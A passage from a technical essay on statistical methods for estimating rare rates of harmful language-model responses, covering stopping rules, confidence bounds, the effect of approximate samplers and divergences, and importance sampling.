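The relative formulas are hard to use in practice because the evaluator has to know p to choose n. A cautious guess at p helps, but if it is 100 times too low, the test will be 100 times too long. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) points out that if p has no lower limit, no fixed sample size can guarantee a given relative error. For any n, a model with a rate of 0.01/n will produce no harmful responses in 99% of tests. The evaluator will then report a rate of zero, which has a relative error of 1.

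Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, solved this problem by fixing the number of harmful responses instead of the total. As Huber restates it for yes-or-no outcomes, the rule has four steps:

1. Choose ε and δ, and compute k = 1 + 4(e − 2)(1 + ε) ln(2/δ)/ε², rounded up, where e ≈ 2.718.
2. Draw responses one at a time and grade each one.
3. Stop at the k-th harmful response, and let T be the total number of responses drawn.
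4. Report p̂ = k/T.

For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, k is 319. If the 319th harmful response comes after 3.04 million responses, the estimate is 1.05 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing the estimate by 1.2 and by 0.8 gives limits of 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.31 × 10⁻⁴, and p is between them with at least 95% confidence.

Step 1 does not use p. Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, explains why using the waiting times between harmful responses. Each wait has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, which is almost equal to the mean when p is small. The average of k waits therefore has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√k, whatever p is. The rate affects only the length of the test, which averages k/p responses, or about 32,000 at p = 0.01, 3.2 million at 10⁻⁴ and 319 million at 10⁻⁶.

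The rule also works for a grader that gives scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator adds up the scores until the total reaches the value in step 1 and divides that value by the number of responses. The result estimates the average score, not the probability that a score exceeds a cut-off.

Later rules need fewer harmful responses for the same guarantee. Chen proves that 236 are enough for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. A 20% overestimate means that k harmful responses arrived when only k/1.2 were expected. The exact Chernoff expression requires this expected count to be at least about 196.4, so k must be at least 1.2 × 196.4 ≈ 235.6, which rounds up to 236.

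Huber's 2013 method, the Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme, needs even fewer samples. For each response, the evaluator also draws a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The test stops at the k-th harmful response, and the estimate is (k − 1)/R, where R is the sum of all the exponential numbers. These random numbers make the distribution of the relative error exactly the same for every p, so the evaluator can compute the smallest sufficient k numerically instead of relying on a bound. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the smallest sufficient k is 97.

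The table compares these requirements at 20% relative error and 95% confidence.

| Method | Harmful responses, fixed or expected | Responses at p = 10⁻⁴ | Must p be known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 96 | 960,000 | yes |
| Huber's exponential method | 97 | 970,000 | no |
| Chernoff bound, exact expression | 196 | 1.96 million | yes |
| Chen's stopping rule | 236 | 2.36 million | no |
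| Chernoff bound with ε²/3 | 277 | 2.77 million | yes |
| Dagum and colleagues' stopping rule | 319 | 3.19 million | no |

An evaluator who uses Huber's method therefore needs almost no extra samples to make up for not knowing p in advance. His estimate is also right on average, whereas k/T is too high on average, by about 0.3% when k is 319. His 2022 refinement saves samples only for common events. In his calculations for ±10% at 99% confidence, it needs about a quarter fewer samples than the 2013 method at p = 0.9 and slightly more at p = 0.1.

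*Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, a review by Wu and Kawai (2025), describes a rule by Dagum and colleagues that can save samples by estimating the variance first. The rule makes a rough estimate of the mean, then estimates the variance, and sets the final sample size from both. It saves many samples when outcomes vary little compared with their mean. It saves little for rare harm labels, because their variance, p(1 − p), is almost p, which is much larger than the squared mean, p².

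An evaluator may also accept a limit on the typical error, measured as the root-mean-square relative error ε, instead of a 95% guarantee. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) proved that stopping at a fixed number of harmful responses is the best possible strategy in the worst case as ε approaches zero. This takes about 1/(ε²p) samples, which contain about 1/ε² harmful responses, or 25 for a typical error of 20%.

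### A run that does not stop

If p is 10⁻⁹, sampling until 319 harmful responses appear takes about 319 billion responses, and if p is zero, the sampling never ends. The evaluator should therefore set a cap on the number of responses before the run starts.

Chen gives a capped rule whose guarantee holds whether or not the run reaches the cap. The evaluator chooses an additive margin α, a relative margin ε and a failure probability δ, and computes

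L = ε ln(2/δ) / ( α[(1 + ε)ln(1 + ε) − ε] ) and W = (α/ε + α)L.

The run ends as soon as the number of responses exceeds L or the number of harmful ones exceeds W. With probability above 1 − δ, the estimate is then within α of p or within a relative error of ε.

This is the earlier relative guarantee with a floor at p₀ = α/ε, because the relative margin εp is larger than α exactly when p is above p₀. With p₀ = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, α is 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the cap L is about 196 million responses. The run stops early if it reaches 236 harmful responses before the cap.

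Suppose the run reaches the cap with 40 harmful responses. The estimate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, and the evaluator can report that p is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and therefore below the floor. If the true rate is 10⁻⁴, the run ends after about 2.4 million responses. Chen also shows that a fixed sample just above L gives the same guarantee, so stopping early saves samples when harmful responses are more common. Hoeffding's formula requires about 46 trillion responses for an additive error of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

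### No harmful outputs at all

Many tests are much smaller than this and find nothing. If the rate is p, the probability that n responses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can reject any rate for which this probability is below 5%, and the largest rate that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If all n sampled responses are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is about 3/n. For 10,000 responses to one request, the number Angell and colleagues drew, the bound is about 0.0003.

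This bound works well for release thresholds. Showing that p is below the earlier threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 6 million responses without a harmful one. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 192 million responses.

However, a test that allows no harmful responses will fail many models that meet the threshold. A model whose rate of harmful responses is half the threshold passes only 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the threshold passes 74% of the time. Allowing up to three harmful responses raises the pass rate for the model at half the threshold to 46%, but the test then requires about 15.5 million responses to support the same conclusion. The evaluator has to fix the allowed number beforehand and report every attempt, because repeating the test makes a false pass more likely. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing the test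 that allows no harmful responses, but a 23% chance of passing it at least once in five separate attempts.

The same reasoning gives an interval when harmful responses do appear. The Clopper–Pearson interval for S harmful responses out of n contains every rate that is compatible with the count in both directions. At 95% confidence, the limits are defined as follows:

- The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of S or more harmful responses is 2.5%. (It is zero if S is zero.)
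- The upper limit is the rate at which the probability of S or fewer harmful responses is 2.5%.

Statisticians call the interval exact because it comes from the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation. If n is fixed in advance, the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, however rare the harm is. The table shows the interval for tests of a million responses.

| Harmful responses | Estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper ÷ lower |
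|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | infinite |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 220 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 |
| 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 |
| 96 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.17 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 |

The upper limit for zero harmful responses is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because the interval allows only half of the 5% error probability at the upper end. An evaluator who wants only an upper bound can allow the full 5% there, which gives 3/n.

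Neither the 3/n bound nor the Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees a limit on relative error. If the harm is rare enough, the test will almost certainly find no harmful responses. The interval's lower limit is then zero, so rates of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻²⁰ are both inside it. Reporting a positive number such as 1/n instead of zero doesn't help, because a model whose true rate is a thousand times lower than that number would probably also produce no harmful responses, and the estimate would be a thousand times too high.

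Wu and Hilton faced this problem when choosing a baseline for their experiments on small transformers. They gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. Direct sampling would have returned zero for most of their target outputs, so they represented it by the best single constant, the same guess for every output. This is slightly harsh on direct sampling for the most probable outputs, since an output with probability 10⁻⁵ has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in that many samples. At 10⁻⁶, the chance is only 6%.

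### Exponentially small rates

The factor 1/p also prevents direct sampling from being an approximation scheme (FPRAS) in general, because harm rates can be exponentially small in the length of the response, while an FPRAS must run in polynomial time. Suppose only one response counts as harmful, it is 100 tokens long, and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half. The harm rate is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and getting 96 harmful responses would take about 10³² samples. Each further token in the harmful response doubles the number of samples needed, so that number grows faster than any polynomial in the length.

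Mitzenmacher and Upfal make the same point with a counting problem. Given a list of clauses, each requiring certain yes-or-no variables to have certain values, the task is to count the settings of all the variables that satisfy at least one clause. The obvious algorithm tries random settings. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, of which perhaps only 10,000 satisfy a clause. After 2⁵⁰ tries, about a million billion, the chance of finding even one is about 1 in 100 billion. An input with 100 satisfying settings and one with a million would almost certainly both give a result of zero.

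An FPRAS can exist even when the probabilities are exponentially small, and Mitzenmacher and Upfal give one for this problem. Their algorithm picks a clause at random, with probability proportional to the number of settings that satisfy it, and then picks a random setting that satisfies the clause. It counts the setting only if no earlier clause is also satisfied, so each satisfying setting counts once. With t clauses, each draw counts with probability at least 1/t, and 3t ln(2/δ)/ε² draws are enough. The algorithm works because the settings that satisfy a clause can be read directly from it. An evaluator usually has no comparable description of a model's harmful responses.

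Direct sampling runs in polynomial time if p is guaranteed to be at least one over some polynomial in the input size. A fixed floor p₀ similarly limits the number of samples to a constant times 1/p₀, because the evaluator never has to resolve rates below p₀. For a floor of one in a million, the limit is roughly 100 to 200 million responses, depending on the method.

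## What a sampler with small total-variation error does to a rare rate

The sample sizes above assume that every response comes from the model under test, with the prompts and decoding settings that define p. Evaluators often have only an approximation of this setup, such as a compressed copy of the model or last month's prompts. Let P be the distribution that defines p, Q the distribution the evaluator samples, and q the probability of a harmful response under Q. If the total-variation (TV) distance between P and Q is at most η, then q is within η of p by the event bound from earlier.

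### More samples give a precise estimate of the wrong rate

The error of the estimate p̂ has two parts:

|p̂ − p| ≤ |p̂ − q| + |q − p|.

The sampling error, |p̂ − q|, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The gap between the sampler's rate and the model's rate, |q − p|, can be as large as η and does not depend on n.

Suppose p = 10⁻⁵, η = 10⁻⁴ and q = 6 × 10⁻⁵. If a million responses from the sampler contain 60 harmful ones, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. If 100 million responses contain 6,000, the interval narrows to 5.85 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.15 × 10⁻⁵. Both intervals contain q but not p.

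A valid interval for p must extend η further at each end. It runs from 0 to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after a million responses, and from 0 to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ after 100 million. The upper bound after n harmless responses also increases by η, to 3/n + η. With η = 10⁻⁴, 30,000 harmless responses give a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a billion give 1.00003 × 10⁻⁴.

The actual gap may be much smaller than η. Suppose the sampler copies the model except that it replaces a random fraction η of the responses with responses from another source, whose harm rate is r. Then q − p = η(r − p). If r is 2p, the sampler's rate is too high by ηp, which is negligible relative to p. If r is 1, the sampler's rate is too high by almost η. The TV distance doesn't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator who believes the gap is small needs separate evidence about the harmful responses.

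### How small the distance must be

For an estimate to have relative error at most ε, the gap |q − p| has to be less than εp. Since the gap could equal η, the evaluator needs η below εp, with room for sampling error. One simple choice is η = εp/2, which is 10⁻⁵ for p = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.2.

If the allowance is split evenly, the sampling error must stay within 10% of p instead of 20%, so the evaluator needs about 384 expected harmful responses instead of 96. If η is only εp/10, about 119 are enough. It is therefore worth making η much smaller than εp/2 when that is easy to do.

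The evaluator doesn't know p in advance but can set η from the floor p₀. With p₀ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.2, εp₀/2 is 10⁻⁷.

### The coupling argument

A different argument gives a stricter requirement that applies to every procedure, not just counting. The TV distance is the smallest possible probability that paired draws from P and Q differ, so each draw from Q can be paired with a draw from P such that the two differ with probability at most η. A draw from Q is contaminated if it differs from its partner. The probability that at least one of n draws is contaminated is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of contamination, which is at most nη.

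If no draw is contaminated, the evaluator has the same responses that P would have produced, so any analysis gives the same result. A procedure that fails with probability δ on n responses from P therefore fails with probability at most δ + nη on n responses from Q.

For 960,000 responses, nη stays below 0.05 only if η is below about 5.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 190 times smaller than the 10⁻⁵ from the previous calculation. The coupling argument is stricter because it requires every draw to be uncontaminated, while an estimate of a rate can still be accurate with a few contaminated draws. With η = 10⁻⁵, the expected number of contaminated draws is at most 9.6. Even if all of them change a label, the expected count of 96 harmful responses changes by at most 10%. With η = 10⁻³, the expected number of contaminated draws could be as high as 960, ten times the expected number of harmful responses.

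The stricter requirement is useful for procedures that choose their next step based on earlier results. In *Parameter estimation for Gibbs distributions*, Harris and Kolmogorov (2020) prove a version for procedures whose number of draws is random. Suppose a procedure makes T draws on average and fails with probability γ when the samples are exact. If η is at most γ/T and the evaluator stops the run after at most 1/η draws, the procedure fails with probability at most 3γ on the approximate samples. Contamination, hitting the cap and the original failure probability each contribute at most γ.

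The stopping rule by Dagum and colleagues takes 3.19 million draws on average at p = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.2. With γ = 0.05, the theorem requires η to be at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and caps the run at 64 million draws. The overall failure probability could then be 15%. The evaluator can bring it back to 5% by setting γ = 1/60, but the rule then stops at the 414th harmful response instead of the 319th, and η must be at most 4 × 10⁻⁹.

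### When more computation reduces the distance

Some samplers can reach these distances with little computation. Many of them are Markov chains, which start from an arbitrary outcome and change it at random, step by step, until its distribution is close to the target. If a fixed number of steps halves the remaining distance, reducing it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ takes only about 13 more halvings.

*Approximately Counting Independent Sets of a Given Size in Bounded-Degree Graphs* (Davies and Perkins, 2023) mentions that some researchers use a weaker definition of an efficient sampler, which allows time polynomial in 1/η instead of log(1/η). The difference is large for rare harms. If p falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ and the evaluator keeps η at εp/2 with ε = 0.2, then η falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. This multiplies 1/η by 10,000 but log(1/η) by only 1.8.

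| Cost of one sample | Increase in cost per sample | Increase in number of samples | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to log(1/η) | 1.8 times | 10,000 times | 18,000 times |
| proportional to 1/η | 10,000 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

Even the better kind of sampler does not remove the factor 1/p, because its responses have nearly the right distribution and so almost all of them are harmless.

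### When the distance is fixed

Other samplers, such as compressed copies and surrogates, have no setting that brings them closer to the target. A compressed copy stores the model's weights with fewer bits, so it takes fewer computing resources to run. A surrogate is a smaller model trained to imitate the original. If a copy's TV distance from the original is 0.02, tests on the copy alone cannot show that the original's harm rate is below 2%, even with billions of responses. If the copy gives a harmful response, the evaluator can still use the original's token probabilities to compute how likely the original is to give the same response.

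Decoding settings can also create a fixed TV distance. Top-p decoding keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 0.95, then discards the others and rescales. If the discarded tokens had total probability c, the TV distance between the old and new next-token distributions is exactly c. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with the first token of a refusal 97% of the time. With top-p at 0.95, it starts that way every time. If harmful answers with a total probability of 0.0005 all start with discarded tokens, the test will never produce them. This is a problem only if the deployed model uses different settings, because otherwise the truncated distribution is the right one to test.

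Old prompts have the same effect even if the model and its settings are unchanged. The TV distance between the two distributions of prompt–response pairs then equals the distance between the two prompt distributions. Suppose 1% of today's prompts are of a new kind that didn't exist when the evaluator collected the test prompts. If the harm rate is 10⁻⁶ on the old kinds and 10⁻³ on the new kind, today's overall rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A test on the old prompts will give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of 11, and using a thousand times as many old prompts won't correct it.

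### How errors accumulate over tokens

Small errors in each token's distribution can add up to a large distance between distributions of whole responses. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves the basic bound by starting with a sampler that uses an approximate next-token distribution at every position, then switching to the exact distribution one position at a time. Each switch moves the distribution of responses by the distance between the two next-token distributions at that position, averaged over response beginnings drawn from the exact model. By the triangle inequality, the total distance is at most the sum of these averages.

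A distance of 10⁻⁶ per token over 1,000 tokens can therefore add up to a distance of 10⁻³ for the whole response, which is 100 times a harm rate of 10⁻⁵. The floor of one in a million requires a total of at most 10⁻⁷, so the distance per token would have to average at most 10⁻¹⁰.

*SimpleMark* (2026), which describes a method for hiding a statistical mark in generated text, gives a slightly better bound by coupling. For a language model, the argument pairs the two models' tokens one by one. As long as the tokens have matched so far, both models are continuing the same text, and the next tokens differ with probability at most η₁, if η₁ bounds the distance after every possible beginning. The chance of a mismatch somewhere in L tokens is then at most

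1 − (1 − η₁)^L ≤ Lη₁.

For 1,000 tokens with a total-variation error of 10⁻⁶ per token, the coupling bound and the sum of the per-token errors are nearly equal. At 10⁻³ per token, the coupling bound is 0.63, while the sum is 1, which gives no information.

Per-token probability ratios multiply over a response, so if each token's probability under Q is within a factor of e^0.001 of its probability under P, the probability of any 1,000-token response is within a factor of e^(1,000 × 0.001) = e, or about 2.72. The harm rate under Q is therefore also within a factor of 2.72 of the rate under P.

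A sampler with this ratio guarantee can be farther from the model in TV distance and still give a better estimate of a rare harm rate. If each token is nearly a fair coin flip, the sampler's TV distance from the model can reach about 0.013, which is 13 times the 10⁻³ in the example above. For p = 10⁻⁶, the sampler's harm rate is between 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. A sampler known only to be within 10⁻³ of the model in TV distance could have any harm rate from 0 to about 10⁻³.

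The factor of 2.72 is itself pessimistic, because it assumes that the errors on all 1,000 tokens go in the same direction. Differential privacy, a field that limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of an algorithm's output, has a better bound for long sequences. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, quotes the result, known as advanced composition. If r is the limit on the log-ratio per token, then for any small d > 0,

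P(A) ≤ e^(r′) Q(A) + d, where r′ = r√(2L ln(1/d)) + Lr(e^r − 1).

With r = 0.001, L = 1,000 and d = 10⁻⁷, r′ is about 0.18. The bound is then 1.2 times Q(A), plus 10⁻⁷. If the sampler's harm rate is 10⁻⁶, the model's rate is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

Few compressed models are likely to meet such a tight ratio limit. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, as *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes. If compression changes every logit by at most a, each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2a), because the token's own exponential and the sum over all tokens can each change by a factor of up to e^a. Guaranteeing a factor of at most e^0.001 this way requires every logit to be within 0.0005 of its original value. With logit errors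 of up to 0.05, the factor for 1,000 tokens could be as large as e^100, too large to be a useful bound. Top-p decoding has no ratio guarantee, because it gives the discarded tokens probability zero.

### Guarantees between a ratio and a distance

Limits on several standard measures of difference are stricter than a limit on the TV distance but looser than a limit on every ratio. In the definitions below, P/Q is a response's probability under P divided by its probability under Q.

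- **Maximum log-ratio:** the largest absolute value of ln(P/Q) over all responses.
- **The (ε, δ) bound of differential privacy:** P(A) ≤ e^r Q(A) + d for every event A. (The letters r and d replace ε and δ, which already stand for relative error and failure probability.)
- **Rényi divergence of order α:** the logarithm of the average of (P/Q)^α under Q, divided by α − 1, for α above 1.
- **Chi-squared divergence:** the average of (P/Q − 1)² under Q.
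- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:** the average of ln(P/Q) under P.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, derive limits on P(A) from many such measures by the same method. They reduce each response to a yes-or-no label, which here would be "harmful" or "not harmful". This cannot increase the divergence between the distributions (the data processing inequality). They then compute the divergence between the two label distributions and solve for P(A). For chi-squared divergence, the divergence between the label distributions is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Since this is at most χ², the chi-squared divergence between the full distributions, p is at most q + √(q(1 − q)χ²).

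The table gives the limits on the model's harm rate when the sampler's rate q is 10⁻⁶. Each measure is 0.1, except d, which is 10⁻⁶, and each guarantee holds with P and Q in either order. The Rényi formula is Mironov's.

| Guarantee | Upper limit on P(A) | Upper limit at q = 10⁻⁶ | Lower limit at q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum log-ratio r | e^r q | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| (ε, δ) bound, with r and d | e^r q + d | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
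| Rényi divergence R, order 10 | (e^R q)^(9/10) | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rényi divergence R, order 2 | (e^R q)^(1/2) | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Chi-squared divergence χ² | q + √(q(1 − q)χ²) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| KL divergence | (KL + ln(1 + q(e^c − 1)))/c, for the best c > 0 | 0.012 | practically 0 |
| TV distance η | q + η | 0.10 | 0 |

The upper limits range from 1.1 to 100,000 times the sampler's rate. Only the maximum log-ratio gives the same factor at every q. The (ε, δ) bound is nearly as good if d is well below the rate, but d sets a floor on the upper limit, as η does.

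For Rényi divergence, the order matters most. Raising the order gives more weight to the responses with the largest ratios, where a rare harm could be hidden. At order 100, the upper limit would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. At order 2, the limit is proportional to √q, so the possible factor between the two rates grows as the harm becomes rarer. The same happens with chi-squared divergence. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) rejects a standard variance-based bound for this reason. The paper studies the relative change in a rare event's probability when a model's parameters change slightly. The variance-based bound on this change grows as one over the square root of the probability, even when the true sensitivity stays moderate.

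KL divergence gives a weak limit because it is an average over all responses, and a rare event contributes little to it. If a sampler gives harmful responses one time in a million, a model that gives them 1.2% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the sampler has a KL divergence of only about 0.1 from it. A model that always gives the sampler's harmful responses has a divergence of ln(10⁶), or about 13.8. Dupuis and colleagues' upper bound therefore gives no information once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm of one over the sampler's rate.

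Still, KL divergence is easy to measure. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that the divergence between two models' distributions over texts equals the expected sum of their per-token divergences. An evaluator can therefore estimate it by generating text with one model and comparing the two models' next-token distributions at each position. An average divergence of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 tokens.

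It is better to use this figure directly than to convert it to a TV distance first. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the usual conversion, KL ≥ 2 TV², so a divergence of 0.1 implies a distance of at most 0.22. Going through the distance would give an upper limit of 0.22 on the harm rate instead of 0.012. A simpler formula follows from an inequality in *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024):

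P(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/Q(A)).

It gives 0.057 in this example, which is looser but needs no search for the best c.

### Testing the distance with a discriminator

If no theorem bounds the distance, the evaluator may try to measure it with a discriminator, a classifier that sees one response at a time and guesses whether it came from P or Q. OpenAI's researchers used a discriminator to compare simulated conversations with real ones. Suppose a fair coin decides the source of each response, and let B be the set of responses that the discriminator attributes to P. Its accuracy is

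½ + ½(P(B) − Q(B)).

The difference P(B) − Q(B) is the discriminator's advantage over guessing. Since B is an event, the advantage can't exceed the TV distance. An accuracy of 53% means an advantage of 0.06, so the TV distance is at least 0.06, apart from sampling error.

If a trained discriminator has an accuracy of 50%, that puts no upper limit on the TV distance, because it may miss differences that a better one would find. The best possible discriminator attributes a response to P exactly when P gives it the higher probability, and its advantage equals the TV distance. No discriminator's advantage can exceed that distance, by the data processing inequality, which *Average hardness of SIVP for module lattices of fixed rank* (2025) states for TV distance. Processing a response, for example by reducing it to a guess about its source, can hide a difference between the distributions but can't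 create one.

Finding the best discriminator can also be computationally hard. Feng, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems*, recall a result about distributions given as circuits that turn random bits into samples. Deciding whether the total-variation distance between two such distributions is small or large is complete for the complexity class statistical zero-knowledge, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Researchers know of no efficient algorithm that solves it in general.

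Even the best discriminator needs many comparisons to detect a small distance. Over N comparisons, an accuracy near one half has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√N. The advantage is 2 × accuracy − 1, so its standard deviation is about 1/√N. With 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.01, so the evaluator could not reliably tell an advantage of 0.005 from zero.

A better analysis of the same guesses wouldn't help. If the true advantage is a, each guess provides on average about a²/2 of evidence against pure chance, again measured as a log-ratio of probabilities. The total after N guesses is about Na²/2, which is small unless a is at least around 1/√N. The evaluator would need about 38 billion comparisons for an advantage of 10⁻⁵ to reach 1.96 standard deviations.

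Searching for a specific harm takes far fewer samples. If the model produces it with probability 10⁻⁵ and the sampler never does, 300,000 responses from the model have a 95% chance of including the harm at least once. But an evaluator who draws that many responses from the model no longer needs the sampler to estimate the rate of that harm.

Token probabilities allow a true upper bound on the distance, unlike a discriminator's guesses. The TV distance is the average of max(0, 1 − Q(w)/P(w)) over responses w drawn from P, and each of these values lies between 0 and 1. Even if all N sampled values are zero, a few unseen responses could have values near 1, so the 95% upper bound on the distance is about 3/N. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within 20% requires η to be at most 10⁻⁷, and showing that with this bound takes at least 30 million responses from the model. At a rate of one in a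 million, about 30 of those responses would be harmful, which is enough to estimate p directly to within about 36%.

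## Reweighting samples from a model that produces the harm more often

An evaluator can use token probabilities both to measure how wrong a sampler is and to correct for the difference. In importance sampling, the evaluator deliberately draws responses from another distribution, called the proposal, that produces the harm much more often than the model under test. The evaluator then counts each harmful response as a small fraction of one.

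### The estimator and its variance

Let P be the distribution of responses that defines the harm rate p, Q the proposal, and h(y) the grader's label for response y. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) gives

p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from Q. The evaluator therefore draws n responses from the proposal, grades them and reports

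p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ).

The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the weight of the response. If the model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸ and the proposal gives it with probability 10⁻², each appearance counts as a millionth of a harmful response. For a language model, the weight is the product of the next-token probability ratios along the response, so the evaluator needs token probabilities from both models under the decoding settings that define p. The proposal must also give positive probability to every harmful response the model can produce, because the average leaves out the share of p that comes from any response the proposal cannot produce.

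The best possible proposal is P_H, the model's own distribution restricted to harmful responses, with P_H(y) = P(y)h(y)/p. Every weight under P_H equals p, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can use it directly, because that would require knowing p already, but it is the right standard for judging other proposals. Dividing one sample's contribution by p gives P_H(y)/Q(y), which has mean 1 under Q. The variance of this ratio under Q is the chi-squared divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. For n independent samples,

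relative variance of p̂ = χ²(P_H, Q)/n.

Direct sampling is the special case Q = P. The ratio is then 1/p for a harmful response and 0 for any other, so its variance is p(1/p)² − 1, and the relative variance is (1/p − 1)/n, which agrees with the earlier formula for counting. By the normal approximation, an estimate within 20% at 95% confidence requires about 96χ² samples from any proposal, or about 96/p for direct sampling.

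The divergence depends on how often the proposal produces harm and on how well its harmful responses match the model's. If q is the harm rate under Q, and Q_H is Q restricted to harmful responses, then

χ²(P_H, Q) + 1 = (1 + χ²(P_H, Q_H)) / q.

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and half of the proposal's responses are harmful (q = 1/2). If the proposal produces harmful responses in the same relative proportions as the model, χ² is 1 and about 96 samples are enough, instead of 96 million. If the proportions match badly, with χ²(P_H, Q_H) = 49, the evaluator needs about 9,500 samples. Raising q to 1 would only about halve that number, while a better match could reduce it about a hundredfold.

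### Sample size as the exponential of a divergence

The variance formula gives a sample size that is sufficient but can be far larger than necessary. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed that about e^L samples are necessary and roughly sufficient, where L is the KL divergence KL(P_H, Q). Under direct sampling, ln(P_H(y)/Q(y)) is ln(1/p) for every harmful response, so e^L is 1/p, as expected.

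Their theorem covers sample sizes on both sides of the threshold, for any t ≥ 0 and any d between 0 and 1:

- With n = e^(L+t) samples, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr( ln(P_H/Q) > L + t/2 ).
- With n = e^(L−t) samples, the probability that p̂ reaches (1 − d)p is at most e^(−t/2) + Pr( ln(P_H/Q) ≤ L − t/2 )/(1 − d).

Both probabilities on the right are over harmful responses from the model. They are small if the log-ratio is rarely far from its average, L. The second bound matters for safety because it shows that, with too few samples, the estimate is usually too low.

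Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the bounds tight. For direct sampling with 96 expected harmful responses, the first bound allows an average error of 32%, while the actual average is about 8%.

One of their examples is the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, with a proposal that flips a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Adding up the binomial terms gives a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and an e^L of about 5. The chi-squared divergence is also about 5, so roughly 490 samples give the answer to within 20%, while direct sampling would take about 6 × 10¹⁸. The 2015 version wrongly gives a probability of about 0.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and an e^L of about 1.7 × 10²⁸, which makes importance sampling look far less effective here than it is.

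The two divergences can also give very different results. If an evaluator uses 100 flips of a fair coin to study a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, e^L is about 3,700, but χ² is about 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^L is never more than χ² + 1 and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. A few rare, very large weights can dominate χ² because it squares them, but they have less effect on L because it uses their logarithms.

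Total variation (TV) distance is much less useful for choosing a proposal. The TV distance between P_H and the model is exactly 1 − p, so it barely rises from 0.9999 at a harm rate of 10⁻⁴ to 0.999999999 at 10⁻⁹, although direct sampling needs 100,000 times as many responses at the lower rate. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived minimum sample sizes from several measures and also found that KL and chi-squared divergence give sharper results than TV distance.

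### What an unbiased estimate guarantees

The importance-sampling estimate is unbiased. Its average over repeated runs is exactly p for every proposal that covers all the harmful responses. Since the estimate is never negative, Markov's inequality applies, and the probability that p̂ is at least p/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

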